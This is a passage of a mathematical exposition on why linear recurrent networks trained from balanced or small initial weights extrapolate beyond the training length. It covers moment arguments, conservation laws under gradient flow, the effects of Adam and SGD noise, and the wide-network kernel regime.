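which is the j-th moment of Z. The teacher gives a random variable Ẑ in the same way, and Ẑ takes at most d* different values.

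Zero loss at length k means that Z and Ẑ have the same moments up to order k − 1, while extrapolation requires all their moments to agree. Extrapolation therefore depends on whether a finite list of moments determines a distribution, which is known as the truncated moment problem. In general it does not. For example, many distributions share the same mean and variance. A distribution concentrated on a few points is an exception.

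### A teacher with one state

When d* = 1 and the teacher's eigenvalue is 0.5, the teacher's response is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. At k = 3, a perfect fit has E[Z] = 0.5 and E[Z²] = 0.25. The variance of Z is then 0.25 − 0.5² = 0, so Z can only be 0.5. Every student eigenvalue that receives any input must therefore be 0.5, and the student agrees with the teacher at every lag.

At k = 2, training fixes only the mean. A balanced student with eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, each with probability 1/2, also has mean 0.5 and fits perfectly. But its response at lag 10 is 0.054 instead of 0.001, because the larger eigenvalue gives it a much longer memory than the teacher has.

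Without balance, the weights on the eigenvalues can be negative, and even k = 3 is too short. Eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1 with weights 0.375, 0.75 and −0.125 produce the correct responses 1, 0.5 and 0.25, followed by 0.5 instead of 0.125.

| Lag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, eigenvalue 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Balanced student, fits at k = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.206 | 0.054 |
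| Unbalanced student, fits at k = 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The variance formula gives zero for the unbalanced student too. The squared distances of its eigenvalues from 0.5 are 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, and 0.375 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.125 × 2.25 = 0. The term with the negative weight cancels the other two. A balanced student has no negative weights, so its variance can be zero only if all the eigenvalues with nonzero weight are equal.

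### Why 2d* moments are enough

For larger teachers, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues rely on the known result that if a random variable takes at most n values, its first 2n moments distinguish it from every other discrete random variable. They cite a lemma from Wu and Yang's *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments* (2018) and Cohen and Yeredor's *On the use of sparsity for recovering discrete probability distributions* (2011). Cohen and Yeredor treat the probabilities as a long vector with few non-zero entries and the moments as linear measurements of it. This makes the problem one of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering such vectors from few measurements.

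A short proof extends the variance argument. Let â_1, …, â_(d*) be the teacher's eigenvalues and define

q(z) = (z − â_1)(z − â_2) ⋯ (z − â_(d*)).

The polynomial q(z)² has degree 2d*. It is never negative on the real line, and it is zero only at the teacher's eigenvalues. Expanding it shows that E[q(Z)²] is a fixed combination of the moments of Z up to order 2d*. Since k > 2d*, all of these moments match the teacher's, so

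E[q(Z)²] = E[q(Ẑ)²] = 0.

An average of non-negative numbers with non-negative weights is zero only if every number with a positive weight is zero. Z therefore takes no values other than the teacher's eigenvalues. This leaves at most d* unknown probabilities, which the responses at lags 0 to d* − 1 determine through an invertible Vandermonde matrix. Z and Ẑ thus have the same distribution, so all their moments agree.

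For a teacher with two states, let the eigenvalues be 1 and 0.5 with probability 1/2 each. The response is 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, 0.53125, …, and it settles at 0.5 instead of fading. Here

q(z)² = z⁴ − 3z³ + 3.25z² − 1.5z + 0.25,

and putting in the five responses gives 0.53125 − 1.6875 + 2.03125 − 1.125 + 0.25 = 0. A balanced student that matches these five numbers can pass input only through eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. Training on sequences of length 5 thus determines a response that never dies out.

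The argument also works directly with matrices. For balanced weights, Cq(A)²B is the squared length of the vector q(A)B, so a perfect fit requires q(A)B = 0. For a memoryless target, q(z) = z, and this becomes the condition AB = 0 from the earlier proof. Both theorems need k > 2 in the simplest case because a memoryless target is a teacher with one state and eigenvalue 0.

If the loss compares the outputs at every time step instead of only the last, the squared gap at lag i receives the weight k − i. These weights are positive, so the perfect fits do not change. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also note that the theory extends to several inputs and outputs. A balanced teacher has a symmetric response matrix at every lag, so the symmetry condition that restricted memoryless targets holds automatically.

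### The Hankel matrix

The truncated moment problem also has a classical test for which lists of numbers can be moments. The test uses a Hankel matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is here the response at lag i + j, with rows and columns numbered from 0. *Optimal estimation of high-dimensional location Gaussian mixtures* (2020) explains that positive semidefinite Hankel matrices characterise the set of possible moments.

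In the example with eigenvalue 0.5, the matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, r), where r is the response at lag 2. Its determinant is r − 0.25, the variance of Z. A balanced student that matches lags 0 and 1 can therefore have any r of at least 0.25, and the teacher has the smallest possible value. For larger teachers too, the teacher has the smallest response at lag 2d* among all balanced networks with the same responses at lags 0 to 2d* − 1, because E[q(Z)²] cannot be negative. If the student's response at lag 2d* equals this minimum, its responses match the teacher's at every lag.

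The first 2d* − 1 moments determine a distribution if we know that it has only d* points. The paper on Gaussian mixtures computes that distribution with Gauss quadrature, a classical method from numerical integration. The student's architecture does not limit it to d* eigenvalues, so we also need the moment of order 2d* to rule out distributions with more than d* points.

### Training sequences that are too short

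The threshold k > 2d* is exact, because at k = 2d* a balanced student can have zero loss and still fail to extrapolate. For example, suppose the teacher again has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and the student has eigenvalues 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. Both distributions have mean 0.75, the same variance and no skew, so the responses agree at lags 0 to 3 and the loss at k = 4 is zero. At lag 4 the student's response is 0.543 instead of 0.531. The eigenvalue 1.25 makes the student's response grow, and by lag 20 it is 10.8 instead of 0.5. Because the loss is already zero, gradient flow that starts at this student stays there.

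For k ≤ 2d* − 1, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove a stronger negative result in an appendix. There are two balanced, stable teachers with d* states each whose responses agree at lags 0 to 2d* − 2 and differ at lag 2d* − 1. For d* = 2, one such pair consists of

- eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 1/2 each, and
- eigenvalues 0.65 and −0.1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

Both teachers have the responses 1, 0.5 and 0.34, followed by 0.26 for the first and 0.2195 for the second. At k = 3 they produce the same loss function, so a training run from a given start ends at the same weights for both, and those weights cannot be right for both. No choice of starting weights or training method can fix this, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two teachers. At k = 2d*, however, a method given d* could still recover the teacher.

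### Which teachers a balanced student can learn

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues defend the symmetric matrix A as customary in theory and practice, but combined with B = Cᵀ it greatly limits the targets the network can match. A balanced network's response at lag j is a sum of terms b_i²λ_i^j with real λ_i, so each term starts positive and then decays, grows, stays constant or alternates in sign. At even lags, the response CA^(2m)B is the squared length of A^mB, so it cannot be negative.

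Some simple targets violate these conditions. The response 2 × 0.5^j − 0.8^j is the difference of two decaying exponentials, and its first three values are 1, 0.2 and −0.14. A balanced student cannot produce the negative value at lag 2. It also cannot delay its input, even by one step, because a delay has zero response at lag 0, and CB = BᵀB = 0 forces B = 0.

Assuming that the teacher is balanced makes a perfect fit possible for a balanced student, but the proof that such a fit extrapolates doesn't use this assumption. If we take q to be the characteristic polynomial of Â, the matrix version works for any linear teacher with d* states. A perfect fit gives q(A)B = 0, so the student's responses obey the same recurrence as the teacher's and agree with them at every time step. If no balanced network has the teacher's impulse response, a balanced student cannot reach zero loss at k > 2d*, so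 the theorem does not apply.

### When the loss is small but not zero

Theorem 8 covers runs that stop early, as it did for memoryless targets. It assumes, among other conditions, that the teacher's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 and that the student's weights are bounded. If the loss is then below some threshold δ, the student's responses at lags 0 to q − 1 are within ε of the teacher's.

The proof measures how far apart the two distributions of eigenvalues are. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the loss is at most δ, the first 2d* moments differ by at most a multiple of √δ. A proposition by Wu and Yang then bounds the Wasserstein distance by a multiple of δ^(1/(4d*)). Finally, the distance bounds the gap at lag p by a multiple of δ^(1/(4d*p)). To bring this below ε at every lag up to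 q − 1, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues choose δ of order

ε^(4d*(q − 1)).

The exponent is proportional to both the teacher's dimension and the horizon. With ε = 0.1, d* = 5 and q = 20, the required loss is about 10⁻³⁸⁰, which is too small to store as a double-precision number. Theorem 8 proves that a small enough loss implies approximate extrapolation, but its threshold gives no practical guidance.

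A more direct argument needs a far less extreme loss. Polynomial division gives

z^j = q(z)²h(z) + r(z),

where q(z) is again the polynomial with the teacher's eigenvalues as zeros and r has degree below 2d*. Add up both sides over the eigenvalues of each network, with the weights b_i² for the student and the corresponding weights for the teacher, and compare the results.

The r part contributes a fixed combination of the gaps at lags 0 to 2d* − 1. Each of these gaps is at most √L in size, where L is the loss. The q²h part is zero for the teacher. For the student, it is at most the largest value of |h| on the student's eigenvalues times the sum of b_i²q(λ_i)². That sum would be zero for the teacher, so it is also a combination of gaps in the loss. Altogether,

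|CA^jB − ĈÂ^jB̂| ≤ K_j √L,

where K_j depends on the lag and on the eigenvalues but not on the loss. For a memoryless target, q(z) = z, h(z) = z^(j−2) and r = 0, which gives back the earlier bound ρ^(j−2)√L.

If all eigenvalues of both networks lie between −1 and 1, bounding the coefficients shows that K_j can be the sum of 2^i × (j choose i) for i from 0 to 2d*. For ε = 0.1, the two arguments require the following losses:

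| Teacher's states d* | Horizon q | Loss by the proof of Theorem 8, ignoring constants | Loss by the direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10⁻⁷⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 20 | 10⁻¹⁵² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 20 | 10⁻³⁸⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 5 | 50 | 10⁻⁹⁸⁰ | 10⁻²⁸ |

The direct bound is still strict for large teachers, and it covers the worst case over all stable teachers of a given size. It also requires the student to have no eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value. Theorem 8 allows such eigenvalues, which can cause large errors at long lags. The student with eigenvalues 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25 has a loss of only 0.00014 at k = 5, a length at which the theory applies, but its response at lag 20 is off by more than 10.

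### Experiments with balanced networks

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues first tested the setting of the theorem, with a teacher of dimension d* = 5 and a student of dimension d = 40. They drew the teacher's eigenvalues from the range 0.6 to 1.05 so that the response would neither fade quickly nor explode. The top of this range slightly violates the stability assumption of Theorem 8. They avoided purely random teachers because a random network often behaves almost like one with fewer states. For each training length k, they measured the largest difference between the two impulse responses over the later lags and averaged the results over three runs.

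The error was high for k below 2d* = 10 and low for k above it. The change was gradual, which the researchers attribute to training runs that did not reach an exact minimum. One student trained at k = 10 followed the teacher for a few steps past the training length and then decayed to zero. Another, trained at k = 20, followed the teacher almost perfectly for as long as they tested. Students with 100 and 200 states gave qualitatively the same results, as did training on 10,000 sampled sequences instead of the population loss.

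The paper's main text describes the training method as gradient descent, but the appendix gives 15,000 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. The moment argument still applies because Adam also preserves balance. Adam computes each weight's update from the history of that weight's gradients. In a balanced student, matching entries of B and C have the same gradient at every step, so they get the same update. The experiment checks the moment argument and shows that training can get close enough to zero loss for the threshold to appear, but it does not test plain gradient descent.

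### Experiments outside the theorem

The next experiments dropped most of the assumptions. The student's A was no longer symmetric, and training used Adam on sampled sequences. The starting weights were small random numbers, which the researchers expect to become approximately balanced when the teacher is balanced. But in the main one of these experiments, the teacher was not balanced. The teacher had d* = 10 states and the student had 50. The teacher delayed its input, so its response was 1 at lag 9 and zero at every other lag.

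The error again fell once k passed about 2d* = 20. Individual runs show how sharp the change can be:

- At k = 8, training covers only lags with a zero response, and the student learned to output zero.
- At k = 18, the student matched the training lags and went wrong shortly afterwards.
- At k = 20, two steps longer, it followed the teacher almost perfectly.

The researchers found a similar transition for a randomly generated unbalanced teacher with 5 states, and for the balanced teacher when the student started from small random weights.

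Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also trained GRUs, the gated non-linear networks from their earlier experiments. A random GRU makes a poor teacher because its output either fades quickly or explodes, so they trained a teacher GRU with 10 states to imitate an arbitrary impulse response. The student GRU had 100 states. Over ten runs per length, the error dropped at a training length of about four times the teacher's dimension, twice the factor for linear networks. A student trained at length 30 stopped matching the teacher beyond the training length, but one trained at length 60 did not. They have no theoretical explanation for the factor of four. They constructed the teacher in only one way, so the factor may differ for other GRUs.

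### A preference for few states

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues interpret their results as showing that gradient descent tends to learn low-dimensional state spaces, in contrast to earlier suggestions that it favours short memory. In the proof, q(A)B = 0, so the vectors B, AB, A²B and so on span at most d* dimensions. If the student starts from the zero state, its state therefore stays in a subspace of at most d* dimensions, even if it has 40 entries. Its memory can still be long. For example, the teacher with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 uses only two dimensions, but the effect of an input never dies out completely.

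The theorem is weaker evidence for such a preference than this description suggests. The proof uses gradient flow only to keep the student balanced. At k > 2d*, all balanced perfect fits have the same impulse response, so a preference among them could not change the impulse response. Any other training method that kept the student balanced would do equally well.

A real preference for few states should be visible at k = 2d*, where many balanced students fit perfectly but the teacher's response is the only perfect fit that a network with d* states can produce. In the first experiment, the student trained at k = 10 did not recover the teacher's response. Optimisation error may be part of the reason, since several of the teacher's eigenvalues were close together and a slightly different response can fit ten lags almost as well.

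The delay experiment supports the claim better, because the student had neither a symmetric A nor a balanced teacher to restrict it. The student failed to extrapolate at k = 18. If training set all later responses to zero, it would have succeeded from k = 10 onwards, since the teacher's only non-zero response is at lag 9. A preference for few states does predict the failure. A network needs at least 10 states to have its first non-zero response at lag 9, and the responses of a network with 10 states obey a recurrence with 10 coefficients. The zeros at lags 10 to 17 fix eight of these coefficients, and the other two can still produce wrong responses at lags 18 and 19. At k = 20, training fixes all ten, and the delay is the only solution with 10 states. A student with 50 states could have fitted the same 20 lags in many other ways, and no theorem in the paper explains why it didn't.

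## From small random weights to approximate balance

The extrapolation theorems for recurrent networks require B = Cᵀ exactly, and random starting weights satisfy this with probability zero. If the entries of B and C are independent Gaussians, the difference Δ = B − Cᵀ is typically about as long as the sum S = B + Cᵀ. The relative imbalance ‖Δ‖/‖S‖, which is 0 in a balanced network, is therefore about 1 before training. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove in Proposition 9 of their paper on targets with memory that gradient flow from very small random weights usually passes through a point where this ratio is close to zero.

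### The sum grows while the difference shrinks

The gradients for B and C have the same form as for a memoryless target, except that e_j is now the gap to the teacher's response m_j = ĈÂ^jB̂. With the factor of 2 restored, they begin with 2e_0 Cᵀ and 2e_0 Bᵀ. If A, B and C all have size about ε, then CB is of order ε², so e_0 is almost exactly −m_0. The remaining terms contain at least one factor of A, which makes them smaller by a factor of about ε. Early in training, then, dB/dt ≈ 2m_0 Cᵀ and dCᵀ/dt ≈ 2m_0 B. Adding and subtracting these equations gives

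dS/dt ≈ 2m_0 S,  dΔ/dt ≈ −2m_0 Δ.

For a balanced teacher whose output is not always zero, m_0 is positive. The sum grows exponentially and the difference shrinks at the same rate, so the product of their lengths stays constant. Suppose both start at length ε. When the sum reaches length r, the difference has length ε²/r, and the relative imbalance is about (ε/r)².

For ε = 0.001 and r = 0.1, the sum has grown a hundredfold, the difference has shrunk to 0.00001, and their ratio is 0.0001. With m_0 = 1 this takes about 2.3 units of training time. The approximation for e_0 is still good at that point, because CB = (‖S‖² − ‖Δ‖²)/4 is only 0.0025.

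If m_0 is negative, the sum shrinks and the difference grows, so the network approaches B = −Cᵀ. A small random start therefore leads to the right sign by itself, whereas an exactly symmetric start requires knowing the target's sign in advance. If m_0 is zero, the leading terms vanish and the argument doesn't apply. m_0 is zero for the teacher that delays its input by nine steps, so Proposition 9 doesn't explain why students extrapolated in that experiment.

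The estimate (ε/r)² also assumes that A is symmetric. Otherwise the lag-1 terms add −m_1(A − Aᵀ)S to dΔ/dt, which grows along with the sum. The difference stops shrinking and settles near −(m_1/4m_0)(A − Aᵀ)S, leaving a relative imbalance of order ε. In the example, this imbalance could be around 0.001 instead of 0.0001. The extra term vanishes if the student's A is symmetric by construction, and it is negligible for a memoryless target, where m_1 = 0.

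### What Proposition 9 proves

The proposition assumes a balanced teacher, more than 20 student states and starting weights equal to ε times independent standard normal numbers. With probability at least 0.75 over these numbers, each ε has a time τ such that the relative imbalance at τ tends to zero as ε does. The proof also covers students whose A is not symmetric, and it shows that A is small compared with S at τ.

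Cohen-Karlik and colleagues follow the weights only until B and C reach a size of about ε^0.75, when the relative imbalance is of order √ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the weights then have size 0.006 and the imbalance is 3%. Taking r = 0.1 extends the approximation past the point where the proof stops.

The probability of 0.75 is less restrictive than it looks. The proof requires the starting lengths of A, B and C to be within 50% of their typical values, and 0.75 is a bound for networks with just over 20 states. With 40 states, the same bound is about 0.985. Also, if we keep the random directions fixed and shrink only ε, the sum eventually dominates unless S is exactly zero at the start.

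A more serious limit is that the proposition concerns one moment early in training, while the extrapolation theorem requires exact balance at the end. To combine the two results, we would have to show that the imbalance is still small at convergence and that a slightly unbalanced perfect fit nearly extrapolates.

### How imbalance affects later lags

For a symmetric A, the moment argument extends to slightly unbalanced students, although Cohen-Karlik and colleagues don't carry this out. Let q again be the polynomial whose zeros are the teacher's eigenvalues. Since B = (S + Δ)/2 and Cᵀ = (S − Δ)/2,

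4 Cq(A)²B = ‖q(A)S‖² − ‖q(A)Δ‖².

The cross terms cancel because A is symmetric. At a perfect fit with k > 2d*, the left-hand side is zero, so q(A)S and q(A)Δ have the same length. If Δ = 0, this reduces to the earlier condition q(A)B = 0. If Δ is small, q(A)S must also be small.

The division z^j = q(z)²h(z) + r(z) from the earlier bound then limits the error at every lag:

|CA^jB − ĈÂ^jB̂| ≤ ½ H_j ‖q(A)Δ‖²,

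where H_j is the largest value of |h| on the student's eigenvalues. The bound depends on the square of the imbalance. For a memoryless target and eigenvalues between −1 and 1, it is at most ½‖Δ‖². A difference of length 0.00001 at a perfect fit could therefore cause an error of at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹ at any lag.

What remains is the stretch between the early phase and convergence. With a symmetric A, the equations for the sum and the difference are exact at all times:

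dS/dt = −GS,  dΔ/dt = GΔ,  where G = 2(e_0 I + e_1 A + e_2 A² + …).

Early on, G is close to −2m_0 I, so the difference shrinks in every direction. Later, some of the gaps e_j can become positive, and the difference grows again in any direction where G has a positive eigenvalue. Growth from 0.00001 back to 0.1 is a factor of 10,000, or about e^9.2, so it would need a positive eigenvalue that adds up to at least 9.2 over the rest of training. That seems unlikely in an ordinary run, but no theorem in the paper rules it out.

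### Quantities that gradient flow conserves

Another approach is to look for functions of the weights that don't change at all during training. One follows from a simple rescaling. Multiplying B by a number c and dividing C by c leaves the impulse response unchanged, and so the loss as well. The gradient therefore has no component along this change, which means that the inner product of B with its gradient equals that of C with its gradient. Under gradient flow, these inner products are −½ times the rates of change of ‖B‖² and ‖C‖². It follows that

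‖B‖² − ‖C‖²

stays constant. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove this law by direct calculation and use it in the proof of Proposition 9, where a bound on the length of B then gives one for C. It also equals the inner product of S and Δ.

Rescaling is only one of the changes of basis that preserve the impulse response. If all the entries of A are free to change, we can use every invertible T and obtain a stronger law, which neither of the papers by Cohen-Karlik and colleagues contains. Take T = I + X with a small matrix X. To first order, the change of basis adds AX − XA to A, −XB to B and CX to C. The loss doesn't change, whatever X is, so the gradients G_A, G_B and G_C satisfy

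AᵀG_A − G_A Aᵀ − G_B Bᵀ + CᵀG_C = 0.

Under gradient flow, each gradient is minus the rate of change of its matrix. Adding this equation to its own transpose gives the derivative of

M = AAᵀ − AᵀA + BBᵀ − CᵀC,

which is therefore zero. The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is ‖B‖² − ‖C‖², so the matrix law includes the law for the lengths.

If the initial weights have size ε, M is of order ε² and stays constant throughout training. This improves on Proposition 9, which concerns one early moment. But the matrix law requires an unconstrained A. If the architecture forces A to be symmetric, a general change of basis would break the symmetry, and only the law for the lengths remains. If it forces A to be diagonal, we can still rescale each state coordinate separately, so b_i² − c_i² stays constant for every i.

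### Why zero does not mean symmetric

A symmetric start has M = 0, but so do many asymmetric weights. AAᵀ − AᵀA is zero for every matrix A that commutes with its transpose, which includes rotations and permutations as well as symmetric matrices. In the cyclic-shift network with w* = 1, for example, A is a permutation matrix and B = Cᵀ, so M = 0, yet the network doesn't extrapolate.

M is zero exactly when no small change of basis reduces, to first order, the sum of the squares of all the weights. This condition limits how large the weights are for the function they compute, but it doesn't restrict which function that is.

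In the diagonal case, the same problem arises from signs. If b_i² − c_i² = 0, then c_i is either b_i or −b_i, and a coordinate with c_i = −b_i contributes a negative weight b_i c_i to the impulse response. For example, we can write the unbalanced student with eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1 and weights 0.375, 0.75 and −0.125 using B = (0.61, 0.87, 0.35)ᵀ and C = (0.61, 0.87, −0.35). Every b_i² − c_i² is then zero, but the student still fits at k = 3 and fails at lag 3.

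The conservation laws allow B = Cᵀ, B = −Cᵀ and mixtures of the two, so they alone cannot explain why training produces symmetric weights. Early in training, when the weights are near zero, one combination of B and Cᵀ grows and the other shrinks, and this determines which relation emerges.

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues first saw the effect in their paper on memoryless targets, where they applied gradient descent to the population loss and plotted the weights during training. B and C started as independent Gaussian vectors with variance 0.00001 per entry, and A started as the identity multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. B and C grew, while the norms of B − Cᵀ and A − Aᵀ remained much smaller than those of the weights. The researchers suspected that conservation laws explained the effect, but left the derivation to future work.

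The equations for S and Δ explain this run well. A is not small at the start, but for a memoryless target the gaps e_1, e_2 and so on are of order ε², so the early dynamics are the same. With 30 states, as in the paper's other experiments, S and Δ would start at length 0.024. The rule (ε/r)² then predicts a relative imbalance of about 0.002 when the sum reaches length 0.5.

The run is weaker evidence about A, because A started exactly symmetric and only had to stay close to symmetric. The lag-1 part of its gradient is a multiple of CᵀBᵀ, whose antisymmetric part is (SΔᵀ − ΔSᵀ)/4. That part's size depends on ‖S‖‖Δ‖, which hardly changes while S grows, so little pushes A away from symmetry. If A instead starts as a small random matrix and the target has memory, the same estimate suggests that A's antisymmetric part stays near its initial size while its symmetric part grows, so A becomes approximately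 symmetric in relative terms.

### The corresponding law for feed-forward networks

Feed-forward linear networks have one conservation law for each pair of neighbouring layers. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues from 2018 for the balance assumption in these networks. Suppose the inputs are white noise, the target matrix is Y, and E = Y − W_h ⋯ W_1 is the error. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, layer l changes at the rate

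dW_l/dt = (W_h ⋯ W_(l+1))ᵀ E (W_(l−1) ⋯ W_1)ᵀ.

Multiplying the rate for layer l + 1 by W_(l+1)ᵀ from the left gives the same matrix as multiplying the rate for layer l by W_lᵀ from the right. Adding the transposes shows that W_(l+1)ᵀW_(l+1) and W_lW_lᵀ change at the same rate, so their difference

W_(l+1)ᵀW_(l+1) − W_lW_lᵀ

stays constant. As with M, the reason is an invariance, here the freedom to insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers.

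If the weights start at size ε, the difference is of order ε² and stays there while the weights grow to order 1, so the relative imbalance falls. Suppose that two layers have one weight each, the target is f(x) = x, and w_2² − w_1² = 10⁻⁶ at the start. Training from small weights of the same sign then ends with the absolute values of both weights within 3 × 10⁻⁷ of 1. Unlike Proposition 9, this argument guarantees approximate balance at convergence.

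A recurrent network has fewer conservation laws because it reuses A. If the loss contained only the lag-1 response CAB, then B, A and C would be three separate layers, and both AᵀA − BBᵀ and CᵀC − AAᵀ would stay constant. The loss also contains CB, in which C directly follows B, so only the sum of these two quantities, which equals −M, stays constant.

### Larger starting weights

The balancing effect weakens as the starting weights grow, and one case shows this exactly. For a memoryless target, if A starts at zero, it stays at zero, and every step of training only involves B and C. The product ‖S‖‖Δ‖ is then constant until convergence, where ‖S‖² − ‖Δ‖² = 4w*. These two equations determine the final imbalance. For w* = 1 and sums and differences of equal initial length, the results are:

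| Initial length of S and Δ | Relative imbalance at convergence |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00000025 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.80 |

If A starts at 0, the student extrapolates even when it is unbalanced. To see how imbalance can do harm, let A = diag(1, 0.5, −0.5, −1), C = 0 and B = β(1, 1, 1, 1)ᵀ with a very large β. This A is symmetric, but ‖B‖² − ‖C‖² = 4β², so the student can never become balanced. Because B is large, tiny changes in C can fit the data, and training finishes before A has moved noticeably. The total movement of A shrinks like 1/β².

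Training at k = 3 on a memoryless target with w* = 1 therefore amounts to finding the shortest C that fits three numbers. In the limit of large β, the products b_i c_i are −1/6, 2/3, 2/3 and −1/6. Balance would have ruled out the two negative products. The student's response is 1 at lag 0, 0 at lags 1 to 3 and −0.25 at lag 4, and it approaches −1/3 at later even lags. The student has zero training loss, but its response never decays to zero.

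Cohen-Karlik and colleagues trained students with 40 states and an unconstrained A on the balanced teacher with 5 states, and varied the scale of the students' random starting weights. At a scale of 0.00001, the threshold stayed near k = 10. At larger scales, the error was higher and the students needed longer training sequences to extrapolate well. When k is at least 45, every student of this size that fits this teacher perfectly also extrapolates, so large starting weights can make extrapolation harder only at shorter training lengths.

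For balanced students, by contrast, the researchers report that the results were not sensitive to the initial scale. This suggests that the harm from large weights comes from imbalance rather than size itself. The comparison isn't entirely clean, since the balanced students also had a diagonal A, while the others had to learn a suitable A from a random matrix.

Small initial weights are not always necessary for extrapolation, although Cohen-Karlik and colleagues conclude that they are. In their earlier experiments with a memoryless target, the linear network extrapolated from Xavier weights, which are not small. With 30 states, Xavier initialisation gives B and C a typical length of about 1.4 each. Small initial weights may matter less when the target is memoryless.

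The appendix describes only runs with Adam, for which neither the conservation laws nor the rule (ε/r)² holds. Adam roughly divides each gradient entry by its recent size, so early in training every weight moves at about the same speed. If an entry of B and the matching entry of C have opposite signs, they approach each other until one crosses zero. After that they grow together, and their difference stays roughly constant. The relative imbalance therefore falls only like ε/r. For ε = 0.001 and r = 0.1, it would be 0.01 instead of 0.0001. At a scale of 0.00001, the weights would still be very nearly balanced.

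### Finite steps and noisy gradients

Finite steps and noisy gradients preserve an exactly symmetric start in a recurrent network, but the conservation laws are less robust. Let G_l be the gradient for layer l of a feed-forward network. One step of size η changes W_(l+1)ᵀW_(l+1) − W_lW_lᵀ by exactly

η²(G_(l+1)ᵀG_(l+1) − G_lG_lᵀ).

The terms proportional to η cancel, even for noisy gradients, because inserting a matrix and its inverse between two layers does not change the error on any example. Noise therefore affects balance only through the η² term. Training for a fixed time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total drift under full-batch gradient descent is roughly proportional to η.

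For two layers with one weight each, this drift can reduce the imbalance, w_2² − w_1². Let δ be the prediction error on an example times its input. A step on that example multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²δ², which brings the network closer to balance as long as η|δ| is below √2. Above √2, the imbalance grows. Once the network fits noiseless data, δ is zero and the imbalance stops changing. With noisy labels, δ keeps fluctuating. For label noise of variance 0.1 and inputs of variance 1, the imbalance halves about every 700 steps at η = 0.1, but only about every 70,000 steps at η = 0.01.

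Wider layers can lose balance in the same way. Suppose W_1 and W_2 both start as the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so they are exactly balanced, and the target matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). After one gradient step with η = 0.1, the two sides of the balance condition differ by diag(−0.01, 0.01).

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, study stochastic gradient descent in networks with several layers and small starting weights. They replace the discrete steps with a continuous random process whose noise depends on the current weights. To solve it, they assume that the layers stay balanced throughout training and that the network's product matrix stays diagonal in the singular directions of the target. They justify the balance assumption by noting that gradient flow preserves balance. In their random process,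 though, the noise adds a drift of the same kind as the η² term, of order η divided by the batch size, so balance holds only approximately.

Their formula for the noise shows when this drift should matter. Without label noise, the noise is proportional to the squared size of the remaining error, so it vanishes once the network fits the data. Along a singular direction of the target, the fluctuations are largest when a two-layer network has learned half of the singular value, or when a four-layer network has learned 60% of it. With label noise, some of the noise remains at the end of training.

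Corlouer and colleagues found that the weights in their experiments were not fully balanced. The noise they measured still behaved much as the balanced formula predicts, and the networks learned the singular values in the same order as under gradient descent, but more slowly. The imbalance was therefore too small to upset predictions about the course of training. Their experiments did not test whether the same is true of extrapolation in recurrent networks, where the effect of a small negative weight on an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value would grow with every additional time step.

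## Very wide networks and classification losses

If the starting weights are balanced, or small enough to become nearly balanced, training tends to end at solutions that use few states. By contrast, Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs* that a network with larger random weights trains exactly like a convolution, a model with one adjustable coefficient per lag, as the number of states goes to infinity. The coefficients at long lags change very slowly, so training favours short memory.

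### A fixed learning speed for each lag

Emami and colleagues write A = W/√d and C = V/√d, where d is again the number of states. They draw the entries of W, B and V from independent normal distributions with mean zero and variances ν_W, ν_B and ν_C. For large d, the largest absolute eigenvalue of A is close to √ν_W, so the network is stable at initialisation only if ν_W < 1.

A very wide network can fit the data through tiny changes to many weights. Each weight stays close to its starting value, so the network trains like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Its outputs during training then depend only on their initial values and on the neural tangent kernel, which consists of the inner products between the gradients of the outputs at the starting weights.

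For the response CA^jB, the squared length of this gradient has three parts:

ρ_j = ν_C ν_W^j + ν_B ν_W^j + j ν_B ν_C ν_W^(j−1).

They come from changing B, V and W. The factor j appears because W occurs j times in the response. The gradients for different lags become orthogonal as d grows, so the kernel is the same as that of the convolution

y_t = √ρ_0 θ_0 x_t + √ρ_1 θ_1 x_(t−1) + √ρ_2 θ_2 x_(t−2) + …

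with learned weights θ_j. Under gradient flow on the population loss, each gap e_j then follows its own equation, de_j/dt = −2ρ_j e_j. With ν_W = 0.3 and ν_B = ν_C = 1, the values that Emami and colleagues use in their experiments, the speeds are:

| Lag j | ρ_j | Time to halve the gap, relative to lag 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.00021 | 9,600 |

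Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the change in the response at lag j after ℓ steps of size η by a constant times ρ_j ηℓ. The number of steps needed to learn a dependence therefore grows exponentially with its lag.

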